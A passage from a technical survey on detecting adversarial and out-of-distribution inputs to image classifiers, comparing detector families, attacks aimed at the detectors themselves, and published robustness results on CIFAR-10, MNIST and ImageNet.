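These steps account for much of the method's success. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used pictures of house numbers as OOD data. At a 5% false positive rate, softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Adding the nudge alone raised the Mahalanobis score's detection rate to 92%, and adding both steps raised it to 96%. The method also detected Carlini-Wagner attacks on the same kind of network better than LID did, with an AUROC of 0.958 compared with 0.822.

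However, the weights α_ℓ come from a logistic regression that needs examples of what the detector should catch. For the OOD results above, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from the same OOD source they later tested on. For attacks, they used attacked versions of 10% of the test images. The main results therefore come from several detectors that share a formula, each fitted to the kind of input it was tested on.

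They also ran a more demanding test in which they fitted the method only on FGSM examples. This is closer to a general detector, because a defender can always generate FGSM examples without knowing what other attacks may arrive. The fit carried over well to some other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell only from 0.958 to 0.939 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it fell from 0.916 to 0.781 for DeepFool, which looks for the shortest way across a class boundary.

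Fitting the method on attacks and then using it to detect OOD data was less reliable. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the share of house numbers caught at a 5% false positive rate fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, still about twice the 20.3% that softmax confidence caught. With a network trained on house numbers, the method still caught between 94% and nearly 100% of photographs from three other collections.

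Capelli and colleagues tested the effect of fitting the weights on a different kind of OOD data from the kind being detected. They used networks trained on CIFAR-100 to detect photographs of places. With weights fitted on places, the AUROC was 0.99. With weights fitted on house numbers, it stayed at 0.99 for an older type of image network but fell to 0.03 for a vision transformer, a newer type to which they had adapted the method. An AUROC that low means the score separated the two sets almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, so the places scored as more ordinary than the CIFAR-100 images. Using only the transformer's last layer, which requires no fitted weights, gave 0.97.

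The Mahalanobis distance can thus serve as a signal for both tasks, but the evidence that one fitted detector can serve both is much weaker. Testing this would require fitting the weights once, then applying them unchanged to attacks and OOD data not used in the fitting.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. *MagNet* describes a detector that uses one trained only on ordinary data. Its score is the reconstruction error

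‖x − AE(x)‖

where AE(x) is the rebuilt input. The autoencoder should rebuild ordinary inputs well and inputs off the data manifold badly, so the error stands in for the distance to the manifold. The defender needs no attacked examples.

A slight perturbation may cause only a slight reconstruction error. *MagNet* therefore adds a second score, whose formula is given in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018). It compares the classifier's softmax outputs for x and AE(x), after dividing the logits by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme. A large difference means that rebuilding the image changed the classifier's answer, even if it barely changed the pixels. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that MagNet is less effective against attacks that minimize the sum of all the changes (the L1 distance),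 even when the attacker does not know about the defense.

A diffusion model can replace the autoencoder for detecting OOD data. It learns to remove noise from images, and its denoising error is the score. Li and colleagues tested a modern diffusion model this way and found that it could fail badly.

They also argue that a better model of ordinary data does not necessarily make a better detector. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under an exact model of the ordinary data, −2 and 2 are equally unlikely, although the OOD source almost never produces −2. Ranking inputs by how unlikely they are under this model gives an AUROC of 0.86. Under a badly wrong model centered far below zero, larger numbers are less likely, so the same method ranks them as more suspicious, which is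 the best possible ranking here and gives an AUROC of 0.92.

The same effect appeared in the internal features of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Li and colleagues modeled each class with a normal distribution, as Lee and colleagues do. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that ignores the features' spread, the model fitted the ordinary data worse but detected OOD data better. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the Mahalanobis distance beat the plain Euclidean one. The best distance evidently depends on the data.

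### Disagreement after a transformation

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify each image and check whether the classifier changes its answer. One simplification reduces the number of color levels, and another smooths each pixel using its neighbors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives a common form of the score:

score(x) = ‖p(x) − p(x')‖₁

where p(x) is the list of softmax values for the original and p(x') the list for the simplified copy. The score runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 2.

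The method assumes that an attack depends on fine detail while the correct answer does not. Reducing 256 brightness levels to 16, for example, puts the values 128 to 143 into a single level, so changing a pixel from 130 to 133 no longer has an effect. But changing a pixel from 127 to 128 moves it into the next level, so a change of 1 becomes a change of 16. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a poorly designed simplification can enlarge a perturbation in this way.

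The defender can set the threshold using only ordinary inputs, but must know a transformation that doesn't change the correct answer. Such a transformation is easier to find for images than for loan records. Rounding a debt-to-income ratio of 0.35 to one decimal place gives 0.4, and the bank's model switches from approval to refusal. The score is 1.0 whether the applicant falsified the ratio or reported it honestly.

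Harmless processing can also resemble an attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tried to identify attacked images from shifts in the probabilities that several deepfake detectors assigned. The method failed because ordinary JPEG compression caused shifts that looked the same.

Xu and colleagues designed feature squeezing to detect attacks, but others have used the idea to detect OOD data. Capelli and colleagues ran it unchanged on unfamiliar photographs, where it was among the better methods that need no OOD examples. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combine the consistency of a classifier's answers under transformations with its energy and a measure of how fragile its decision is. They argue that it is easy to change the model's decision while preserving any single signal.

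Combining signals can help because each detects some kinds of OOD data better than others. In *GOOD* (2025), distance to the nearest neighbors among internal features separated pictures of textures from ordinary pictures better than energy did, while energy worked better on three other collections. Li and colleagues found the benefit of combining signals less consistent. Adding softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis score helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on two other OOD sets.

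### Do OOD scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that OOD scores have a more basic problem than the choice of formula. Confidence and energy scores measure how unsure the model is about the label, and distance scores measure how unusual the internal features are. Neither kind measures whether the input came from a different distribution, so both can flag in-distribution inputs and miss OOD ones.

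A model can be uncertain about an ordinary input and confident about an OOD one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so their correct label is ambiguous. Confidence scores could barely distinguish these photographs from pictures of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs also accepted, on average, more than 60% of OOD ones.

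Distance scores fail when the network has not learned the features that distinguish new inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network's internal features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

To find out how much of the problem a better score could solve, they trained a linear classifier directly on the internal features of both ordinary and OOD pictures. Even with the unrealistic advantage of training on OOD pictures, it could not fully separate the two. This shows that the information is at least hard to extract from those features. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features, but that is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might have done better.

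Much of the rest of the error came from features that did not help distinguish in-distribution from OOD data. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others. Lee and colleagues' layer weights have the same problem, because the best choice depends on data the defender does not yet have.

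Larger models may learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that scale helps. But even a very large network trained on internet-scale data had more than 5% error on new classes similar to those in ImageNet.

### Whether the argument applies to attacks

The argument concerns data from other sources and applies only partly to adversarial inputs. Uncertainty about the label doesn't prove tampering, just as it doesn't prove a new distribution, since an honest applicant can be as close to the bank's cut-off as an attacker. But confidence is somewhat better suited to detecting attacks than new distributions, because an adversarial input is by definition one that the model gets wrong, and low confidence is evidence of a mistake. However, an attacker can raise the model's confidence.

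The point about missing features applies less well to adversarial inputs. A network's features may not distinguish a cat from a dog, but an attack that changes the network's answer must also change the features f(x), because the logits depend on the input only through f(x).

However, the detector does not have the original input for comparison. If the attack moves f(x) into the middle of the wrong class, the last layer looks the same as it would for a genuine member of that class, and no score that uses only this layer can distinguish the two. The attack may still leave traces in earlier layers, in the pixels, or in the classifier's output for a transformed copy of the input. This favors methods that use signals from several of these places, although an attacker who knows which signals are used can try to remove those traces too.

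A second classifier estimates the probability of an attack more directly than the other families of detectors, but only for the attacks in its training data. Similarly, an "anything else" class works only for OOD data that resembles its examples. The other families don't need such examples because they measure a substitute, but each should miss inputs for which its substitute looks normal.

| Family | Trace it assumes | Use for adversarial inputs | Use for OOD inputs | What it should miss |
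|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second classifier** | A pattern shared with the training examples | Yes, with attacked examples | Yes, as an extra class with OOD examples | Attacks or OOD data unlike the examples |
| **Softmax confidence and energy** | An unsure model, or no large logit | Mainly as a baseline | Yes, widely | Any input that gets a confident answer |
| **Kernel density and neighbor distance** | Internal features far from the training examples | Yes | Yes | Inputs whose features lie among those of the predicted class |
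| **Local intrinsic dimensionality** | Changes in many directions at once | Yes, with attacked examples | Tried, but weaker than Mahalanobis | Attacks crafted on another model, or limited to a few features |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | Features far from every class mean, relative to their spread | Yes, usually with fitted layer weights | Yes, usually with fitted layer weights | Inputs whose features lie near a class mean |
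| **Reconstruction error** | A position off the data manifold | Yes | Yes, with mixed results | Slight changes, and OOD inputs that the model rebuilds well |
| **Disagreement after a transformation** | An answer that depends on fine detail | Yes, mostly for images | Yes, although designed for attacks | Changes that survive the transformation, and OOD inputs with a stable label |

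## How out-of-distribution detectors respond to adversarial inputs

Researchers test OOD detectors on adversarial inputs in two ways, and often call both "robustness". In the first, an attack makes the classifier give a wrong label, and the researchers check whether the OOD detector flags the altered input. The applicant who falsified a debt-to-income ratio to get a loan attacked the bank's classifier in this way. In the second, the attack targets the OOD detector itself, as a farm would if it adjusted its accounts until the bank's detector accepted them.

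In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested the same systems against attacks on the classifier and attacks on the detector. One system was OSAD, an image classifier with a built-in detector for new classes. Altering ordinary CIFAR-10 images to fool the classifier cut its accuracy to 42%, but the detector still separated those images from OOD ones with an AUROC of 0.81, down from 0.83 without an attack. Altering the images to fool the detector cut the AUROC to 0.54, while the classifier's accuracy was 78%. OSAD's developers had tested it only with attacks on the classifier, so they missed most of the detector's weakness.

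### Attacks on the classifier

The best-known measurements of this kind date from 2020 to 2024. Chen and colleagues used PGD to change each pixel by at most one of its 256 brightness levels, a budget of 1/255. This cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 94% to 25%. They then ran nine OOD detectors on the attacked images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of clean images.

The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the attacked images. They also flagged 5% of clean images, so most of the detectors barely responded to the attack. On CIFAR-100, they flagged between 0% and 8% of the attacked images. Softmax confidence flagged only 0.06% of them, compared with 5% of clean images, so the attack had made the images look more ordinary to this detector.

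Chen and colleagues conclude that these adversarial images are closer to in-distribution than to OOD data. Their measurements show only that the detectors treat the images that way, which is weaker evidence because detectors also make mistakes on OOD data. When the in-distribution data is CIFAR-10 photographs, for example, a detector can fail to flag an image of a house number.

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test with larger perturbations. They tried four attacks on each of 16 detectors that work on a trained classifier without retraining it. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors for a standard network trained on ImageNet. PGD and FGSM had a budget of 4/255. The last attack could change pixels by any amount, but only within a small patch of the image.

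| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD within a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Softmax confidence** | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| **Energy** | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| **Nearest neighbors** | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| **ViM** | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | 0.9995 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| **Relative Mahalanobis distance** | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The relative Mahalanobis detector subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class mean. This detector and the standard Mahalanobis detector were the only two of the 16 that reliably caught PGD attacks. Lorenz and colleagues attribute their success to the covariance matrix.

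Most of the other detectors had an AUROC near 0 against PGD, so they consistently ranked the attacked images as more ordinary than the clean ones. This is probably because PGD keeps increasing the classifier's error after the label has changed, which produces high confidence and low energy. DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, where confidence is lower, so its images look mildly suspicious.

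A defender could therefore flag inputs with unusually low energy as well as unusually high energy. The exact AUROC for energy was 0.0012, which means that on average only 0.12% of clean images had lower energy than an attacked one. So a second threshold, set to flag the 2.5% of clean images with the lowest energy, would have caught at least 95% of the PGD images. It would also have raised false alarms on the images that the classifier labels most confidently, and an attacker could evade it by stopping the attack earlier.

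The ranking of detectors changed with the network and the data. On a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence was the best of the 16 detectors against DeepFool, with an AUROC of 0.87, but its AUROC against PGD was only 0.44. The Mahalanobis distance had less extreme AUROCs than on ImageNet, with 0.84 against PGD and 0.80 against DeepFool.

Lorenz and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the classifier's answer. Attacks often moved these regions, although DeepFool left them almost unchanged in many images. They therefore propose a definition in which an attacked image stays in distribution but different regions influence the classifier most. This could be a useful description of what attacks do, but it is hard to turn into a detector because the comparison requires the original image.

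### Testing one detector on both tasks

Some detectors target both attacks and unfamiliar data. Rajabi and Bobba (2020), in *Adversarial Profiles*, built one that uses perturbations as a test. They computed a perturbation from each handwritten digit to every other digit. The perturbation from 0 to 8, for example, should make the classifier read zeros as eights but should not make it read other digits as eights.

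Some perturbations were much more specific than others. The one from 0 to 8 worked on 93% of zeros and 10% of other digits, so the method gives it a weight of 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83. The one from 5 to 4 worked on 88.5% of fives but also on 71% of other digits, so its weight is only 0.175.

When the classifier labels a new image "0", the detector applies the perturbations for zero and checks whether the label changes as expected. It should for a genuine zero, but not for a photograph of a bedroom. An attacked 6 that the classifier reads as "0" is harder to catch because its label may change much as a zero's would. But it also keeps some weakened features of a 6, so perturbations designed for other digits tend to work on it too. The detector therefore tries perturbations for several other digits and treats unexpected successes as suspicious.

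The detector caught 92% to 97% of images from four OOD collections, but only 59% to 65% of images from four attacks. These figures are rough because each test used only about 100 images. Rajabi and Bobba also give no false positive rate for genuine digits, so the figures don't show whether the detector is good or just flags a large share of all images. The OOD task was easy, since photographs and house numbers look little like handwritten digits on a plain background. The attacks were not especially subtle either, as FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.2, or about 51 brightness levels.

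A detector that flags both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs may not be able to tell them apart, which matters because they call for different responses. A bank might retrain its model if farms start applying for loans, but it would investigate falsified records.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) tested ten existing detectors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and five kinds of shifted image: FGSM attacks, mirror images, images with about 20% of their area blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis distance separated shifted images from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.84. A small network trained to identify the kind of shift from this distance alone was right only 50% of the time, and one trained on the energy score was right 43% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time if the five kinds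 were equally common.

Attacked images and mirror images got similar scores, both close to those of ordinary images. Images of butterflies and digits scored as more unusual. The detectors seem to have measured roughly how far an image was from the training data, regardless of what made it different.

Jaziri and colleagues prove that reducing each input to a single score unavoidably loses some information. Suppose a detector scores a number by its distance from 0. Then 3 and −3 get the same score, and a source that produces mostly 3s has the same distribution of scores as one that produces mostly −3s. More generally, if different inputs can share a score, there are different sources that no test based on that score can distinguish. Jaziri and colleagues do not prove that attacks and natural shifts are among these sources.

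DISC computes many scores for each image by adding different amounts of noise, removing it with a diffusion model, and comparing the images before and after denoising in several ways. A network trained on these scores identified the kind of shift 71% of the time. Combining the scores of the ten existing detectors also gave 71%, so on CIFAR-10 the improvement appears to come from having several signals rather than from the diffusion model in particular. Both results required labeled examples of every kind of shift. When DISC had to group the images without labels, its accuracy was 51%.

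This experiment used only one attack, FGSM, with a budget more than ten times the one Chen and colleagues used. No attacker tried to evade the detectors. A subtler or better-informed attack could well be harder to identify.

### Attacks on the detector

An attack on an OOD detector can aim for either of two mistakes. In an outlier attack, the attacker alters an OOD input so that the detector accepts it. In an inlier attack, the attacker alters an ordinary input so that the detector rejects it. If g(x) is the detector's score, with higher values more suspicious, and τ is its threshold, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget ε such that

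outlier attack: x is OOD and g(x + δ) ≤ τ

inlier attack: x is ordinary and g(x + δ) > τ

Neither condition involves the classifier's label. Chen and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car. After an outlier attack on a picture of a mailbox, the detector accepts the picture, and the classifier may label it a stop sign because the classifier has no class for mailboxes. After an inlier attack on a picture of a real stop sign, the detector rejects the picture and the car may fail to stop, even if the classifier would have labeled the sign correctly.

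Chen and colleagues attacked detectors that use softmax confidence by running PGD with a new objective, which made the classifier's output more even across the classes on ordinary images and more confident on OOD images. To attack the Mahalanobis detector, they targeted the logistic regression that combines the layers' scores. All their attacks assumed full access to the model.

Changes of 1/255 to both ordinary and OOD images were enough to make most detectors on CIFAR-10 perform worse than chance. AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.10 for softmax confidence, from 0.89 to 0.33 for the Mahalanobis distance, and from 0.99 to 0.25 for outlier exposure. One of the strongest detectors without an attack combined outlier exposure with ODIN, a method that softens the softmax values and slightly changes the input before scoring it. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the attack raised the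 share of OOD images this detector accepted from 4% to 99%.

Chen and colleagues also proposed ALOE, a defense that trains the classifier on attacked versions of both ordinary and OOD images. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.98 to 0.91 under the same attack. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.84 to 0.61, which is weak but much better than the 0.03 that ordinary outlier exposure scored.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that a budget of 1/255 was too small for a serious test, because people still don't notice changes of up to 8/255. They retrained the existing defenses to resist attacks of that size, then attacked each detector directly. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs on CIFAR-10, including those of ATD, a defense the team designed.

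| Detector | No attack | Inlier attack | Outlier attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer** | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| **ALOE with softmax confidence** | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| **ATD** | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

The vision transformer's detector performed best without an attack, but it was useless when both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked. Good performance on clean OOD data evidently gave no protection. ALOE did better under attack, but more often than not it still ranked in-distribution and OOD images in the wrong order.

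Attacking both ordinary and OOD images is the hardest test because each kind moves toward the other side of the threshold, which in effect doubles the attacker's budget. Many real situations are less demanding because an attacker may control only one kind. The columns that report each attack separately are therefore more informative for a defender who knows which error to guard against.

Training against one kind of attack gave little protection from the other. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, ATOM, an earlier defense trained only against outlier attacks, had an AUROC of 0.73 under those attacks and 0.09 under inlier attacks.

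### Matching the statistics of ordinary data

The attacks so far move one image's score past a threshold. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, instead altered images in batches, so that the batch as a whole resembled ordinary data inside the network. Their measure of resemblance was the maximum mean discrepancy, the same statistic that Grosse and colleagues used to detect attacked batches. The attack minimizes

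γ × Σ_ℓ MMD_ℓ + classification loss

where MMD_ℓ is the discrepancy between attacked and ordinary images at layer ℓ, and the classification loss is small when the classifier gives the labels the attacker wants. The constant γ sets how much the attacker cares about evading detection.

The sum over layers was essential. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the last layer before the logits, a detector that used that layer failed, but tests on most earlier layers still caught 80% to 100% of batches of 100 images. Matching every layer at once reduced the detection rate to 3% or less, while 97% of the images still got the wrong label. Testing earlier layers therefore helps against an attacker who ignores them, but is much less reliable against one who matches them too.

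The attack fooled the classifier less often as it got better at evading detection. With γ set to 1, all the attacked images fooled the classifier, and SAMMD, a recent batch detector, caught 20% of batches of 300. With γ at 32, 97% of the images fooled the classifier and SAMMD caught 6% of batches, close to its false positive rate. With γ at 128, SAMMD caught almost none, but only 58% of the images fooled the classifier.

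Larger batches also helped the defender. With 1,000 attacked images for tuning and another 1,000 for testing, SAMMD caught 78% of batches. By comparison, it needed only 30 images to catch ordinary PGD every time. A defender who sees attacks one at a time, mixed with normal traffic, would have neither advantage.

Kaya and colleagues then tested four published detectors that judge single images. They used a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates below 20% and is rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. The kernel density score of Feinman and colleagues fell from 0.75 against PGD to 0.53 against this attack. Two others fell from 0.77 to 0.61 and from 0.71 to 0.65. The fourth fell only from 0.62 to 0.60, but it was already poor against PGD. Kaya and colleagues say the attack brings published detectors "near chance", which fits SAMMD and the density score but overstates the effect on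 the rest.

The same method also hid changes in data that had nothing to do with misclassification. Companies often monitor their models' incoming data for such changes, known as dataset shift. In one test, the incoming pictures changed from Boeing 737s to Boeing 747s. The monitor detected the change every time from 100 pictures, but after the attack it never did, even with 300. In another test, the attack completely hid the effect of artificial snow on photographs. An attacker could use this to keep a model running on data it handles badly without triggering an alarm.

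ReAct, a detector for single OOD images, also failed. It limits unusually large internal features before computing the energy, and it had an FPR95 of 19% on pictures of house numbers. Perturbations of at most 1% of the pixel range raised this to 95%, the same as random guessing.

### Training a detector to resist attack

ATD's results depended heavily on the features it used, which are the internal features of an adversarially trained classifier. Its detector learns to reject artificial features that a second network generates to imitate ordinary ones. The detector also trains on attacked ordinary images and attacked images from a real OOD collection. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced the adversarially trained classifier with a standard one, the AUROC with both ordinary and OOD images under attack fell from 0.69 to 0.03.

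More recent work tries to resist attacks without losing as much performance on clean data. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, start from TRADES, a way of training classifiers that minimizes

CE(f(x), y) + β × max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the classifier's list of softmax values. The first term is the classifier's error on the clean input, and the second is the largest change in output that a perturbation within the budget can cause. Raising β gives more weight to resisting attacks. HALO extends this idea to inlier and outlier attacks, with separate terms that let a defender choose which kind of performance to favor.

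HALO also uses a "helper" term from earlier work on classifiers. It perturbs an image by twice the budget and trains the network to give it the label that a standard model gives the same image perturbed by the original budget. This discourages the network from keeping the same prediction far beyond the budget, which would reduce accuracy on clean images.

Across a standard set of benchmarks, HALO's average AUROC was higher than the next best method's by 0.03 on clean data, 0.09 under inlier attacks, 0.07 under outlier attacks and 0.05 under both. HALO needs a second collection of images to stand in for OOD data, and its protection may be weaker if real OOD inputs look different from that collection. Training also takes longer because the defender must compute attacks throughout.

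The method in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) removes the need for a large OOD collection by changing how the network arranges its internal features and how it learns from attacked images. Its AUROC, averaged over clean data and five attacks, was 0.07 higher than ATD's with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and 0.10 higher with CIFAR-100.

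Some loss of accuracy on clean images seems hard to avoid. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that every method that effectively improves a classifier's accuracy under attack significantly reduces its clean accuracy. The drop was small for ALOE at a budget of 1/255, where clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100. A system that rarely faces attacks may still be better off with a standard detector that avoids this drop.

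### Why the studies disagree

Larger perturbations can have opposite effects in the two experiments. When the attack targets the detector, a larger perturbation budget gives the attacker more freedom. In Chen and colleagues' tests on German traffic signs, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.98 without an attack to 0.73 at 1/255, 0.26 at 2/255 and 0.07 at 3/255. Testing only up to 1/255 would therefore have suggested that the attack weakened the detector but left it working.

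When an attack targets the classifier, a larger perturbation may be easier to detect. The Mahalanobis distance flagged only 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 1/255, but it had an AUROC of 0.84 at 8/255 in experiments by Lorenz and colleagues. The two teams used different networks, so this comparison is only suggestive. The pattern also would not hold for softmax confidence if the attack used the larger perturbation to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong class.

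The choice of attack can affect detection even more than the size of the perturbation. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance detected PGD attacks almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on DeepFool attacks, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of the detector.

Researchers disagree about whether a perturbed picture of a cat is still in distribution, and this also affects the results. Lee and colleagues and Lorenz and colleagues count flagging an attacked ordinary image as a success, while Chen and colleagues and later work on robust OOD detection count it as an error. Li, Chang and Chen criticize earlier detectors for raising unnecessary alarms on such images.

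The same measurements can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a detector is meant to detect attacks or to be a robust OOD detector. Suppose it flags 5% of clean ordinary images, 90% of attacked ordinary images and 90% of OOD images. It detects attacks very well, with a true positive rate of 90% at a false positive rate of 5%. But a robust OOD detector must separate attacked ordinary images from OOD images, and at this threshold the detector does that no better than guessing.

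How to count flagged adversarial images depends on what the system does after a flag. If a person reviews every flagged image, flagging an attacked stop sign that the classifier has misread is better than acting on the wrong label. If the car ignores flagged images, a rejected stop sign may serve the attacker as well as a misread one. If the classifier reads the sign correctly despite the perturbation, flagging it doesn't improve the result for that image, although it might alert the operator to an attack. An evaluation could cover all these uses by reporting separate flag rates for attacked images that the classifier gets right, attacked images that it gets wrong, and OOD images.

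## Attackers who know the detector, and the limits of detection

The bank's softmax detector catches the applicant who lowers the ratio to 0.35 but not the one who lowers it to 0.34, so its detection rate would be 100% in a test that used only the first alteration. Any detection rate measured on a fixed list of attacks has this weakness, because an attacker who knows the detector can choose an attack that isn't on the list.

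### Ten detectors against informed attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers to measure how much an attacker's knowledge of the detector matters. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) or both. In most cases they began with unaware attacks. Their informed attacks then treated the classifier and the detector as a single model and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled both.

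Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, for attacked images, to a digit classifier. They reported that the model either detected attacks with over 80% accuracy or raised the perturbation an attacker needed by more than 150%. In a later test on MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector. An attack designed with that knowledge succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distance between original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%.

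The attacker did not need the model's parameters. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute model on half of the training data and used it to attack a model trained on the other half. Adding the extra class left the attack's success rate at 98% and raised the mean distance only from 5.1 to 5.3.

The table lists all ten designs. On an unprotected digit classifier, the attack needed a mean distance of 2.05.

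| Design | Unaware attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Extra class for attacked images** | Caught 98.5% on MNIST, but only 70% on CIFAR-10 with 40% false positives | Always succeeded on MNIST, distance 2.26 |
| **Separate network that reads the image** | 98% detection accuracy on MNIST | Always succeeded on MNIST, distance 2.31 |
| **Second network on an inner layer** | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10 with 28% false positives | Succeeded on CIFAR-10, distance up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
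| **Principal components of the pixels** | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded by changing only the main components |
| **Classifier limited to the main components** | Not reported | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| **Principal components of inner layers** | 92% false positives on MNIST, 98% on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
| **Maximum mean discrepancy of a batch** | Missed batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | Not needed |
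| **Kernel density** | Worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded on MNIST, distance 3.81 |
| **Disagreement when units switch off at random** | Caught 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success, distance 3.68 on MNIST |
| **Blurring before classification** | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeded with no increase in distance |

Several detectors failed even when the attacker did not try to evade them. The second network, designed by Metzen and colleagues, recognized 99% of FGSM images but did much worse against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the time the attacked image had a higher density than the original.

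The pixel detector worked on MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of a frame whose border pixels are almost always exactly 0, a feature of the dataset that has little to do with attacks. The detector used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary, from most to least important, and looked for unusual values in the least important ones. The attack slightly changed the border pixels, which produced unusual values in those directions. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference between attacked and normal images disappeared.

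The detector that switches off units at random was the hardest to beat. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then changed the attack's objective so that a perturbation had to work on many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of attacks succeeded. A failed adaptive attack is therefore only weak evidence of security, unless the attackers tried hard to find a better objective.

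### What evasion costs the attacker

A detector that an informed attacker can evade may still be useful if evading it requires larger changes to the input. On MNIST, evading the kernel density detector or the random-units detector required changes that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the random-units detector increased the required distance from the original image about fivefold, but the changes remained invisible.

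The cost can also be a weaker attack. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, studied robots controlled by a world model, a network that predicts the next few moments from the current camera image before the robot acts. Their attack slightly alters the camera image to distort this prediction. They measure the distortion, which they call corruption, as

corruption = 1 − cos(z', z)

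where z and z' are the predictions for the clean and altered images, written as lists of internal features. Corruption is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction.

One detector uses the denoiser inside a world model. It scores a predicted future by the size of the denoiser's correction when little noise remains, which should be larger for futures unlike those in the training data. An attacker who knew the detector maximized corruption minus λ times this score, so a higher λ puts more weight on evasion.

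| λ | Corruption | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| **0.5** | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| **2** | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| **8** | 0.064 | 0.06 |

The attacker who put the most weight on evading the detector lost 77% of the attack's effect. Chen, Ji and Guo conclude that the defense holds, because a prediction has to leave the range of natural futures to be badly wrong, and the detector measures that departure.

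The middle rows suggest a weaker conclusion. An attacker only needs to lower the AUROC to about 0.5 to be indistinguishable on average, which happens when corruption is somewhere between 0.241 and 0.156. At that point the attack keeps between 56% and 86% of its effect. Lowering the AUROC further is counterproductive, since a defender can also flag unusually low scores.

The experiment covered only four simulated tasks, and corrupting a robot's predictions does not necessarily cause harm. In a separate test, a strong attack on the predictions cut one robot's success rate only from 97.8% to 96.6%, because the robot kept correcting its course from new camera images.

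### A robust detector is also a slow classifier

Researchers turned to detection partly because it seemed easier than classifying attacked inputs correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this advantage is limited. His proof treats a detector as a classifier that can also output "flag".

Let x be an ordinary input with correct label y, and let d be a distance. A classifier f is robust on x at distance ε if

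f(x̂) = y for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

A detector f is robust on x at distance ε if

f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is y or "flag" for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

A detector has an easier task than a classifier that must label every input, because the detector may flag an altered input instead of labeling it. It must still label the original input correctly, so it cannot flag everything.

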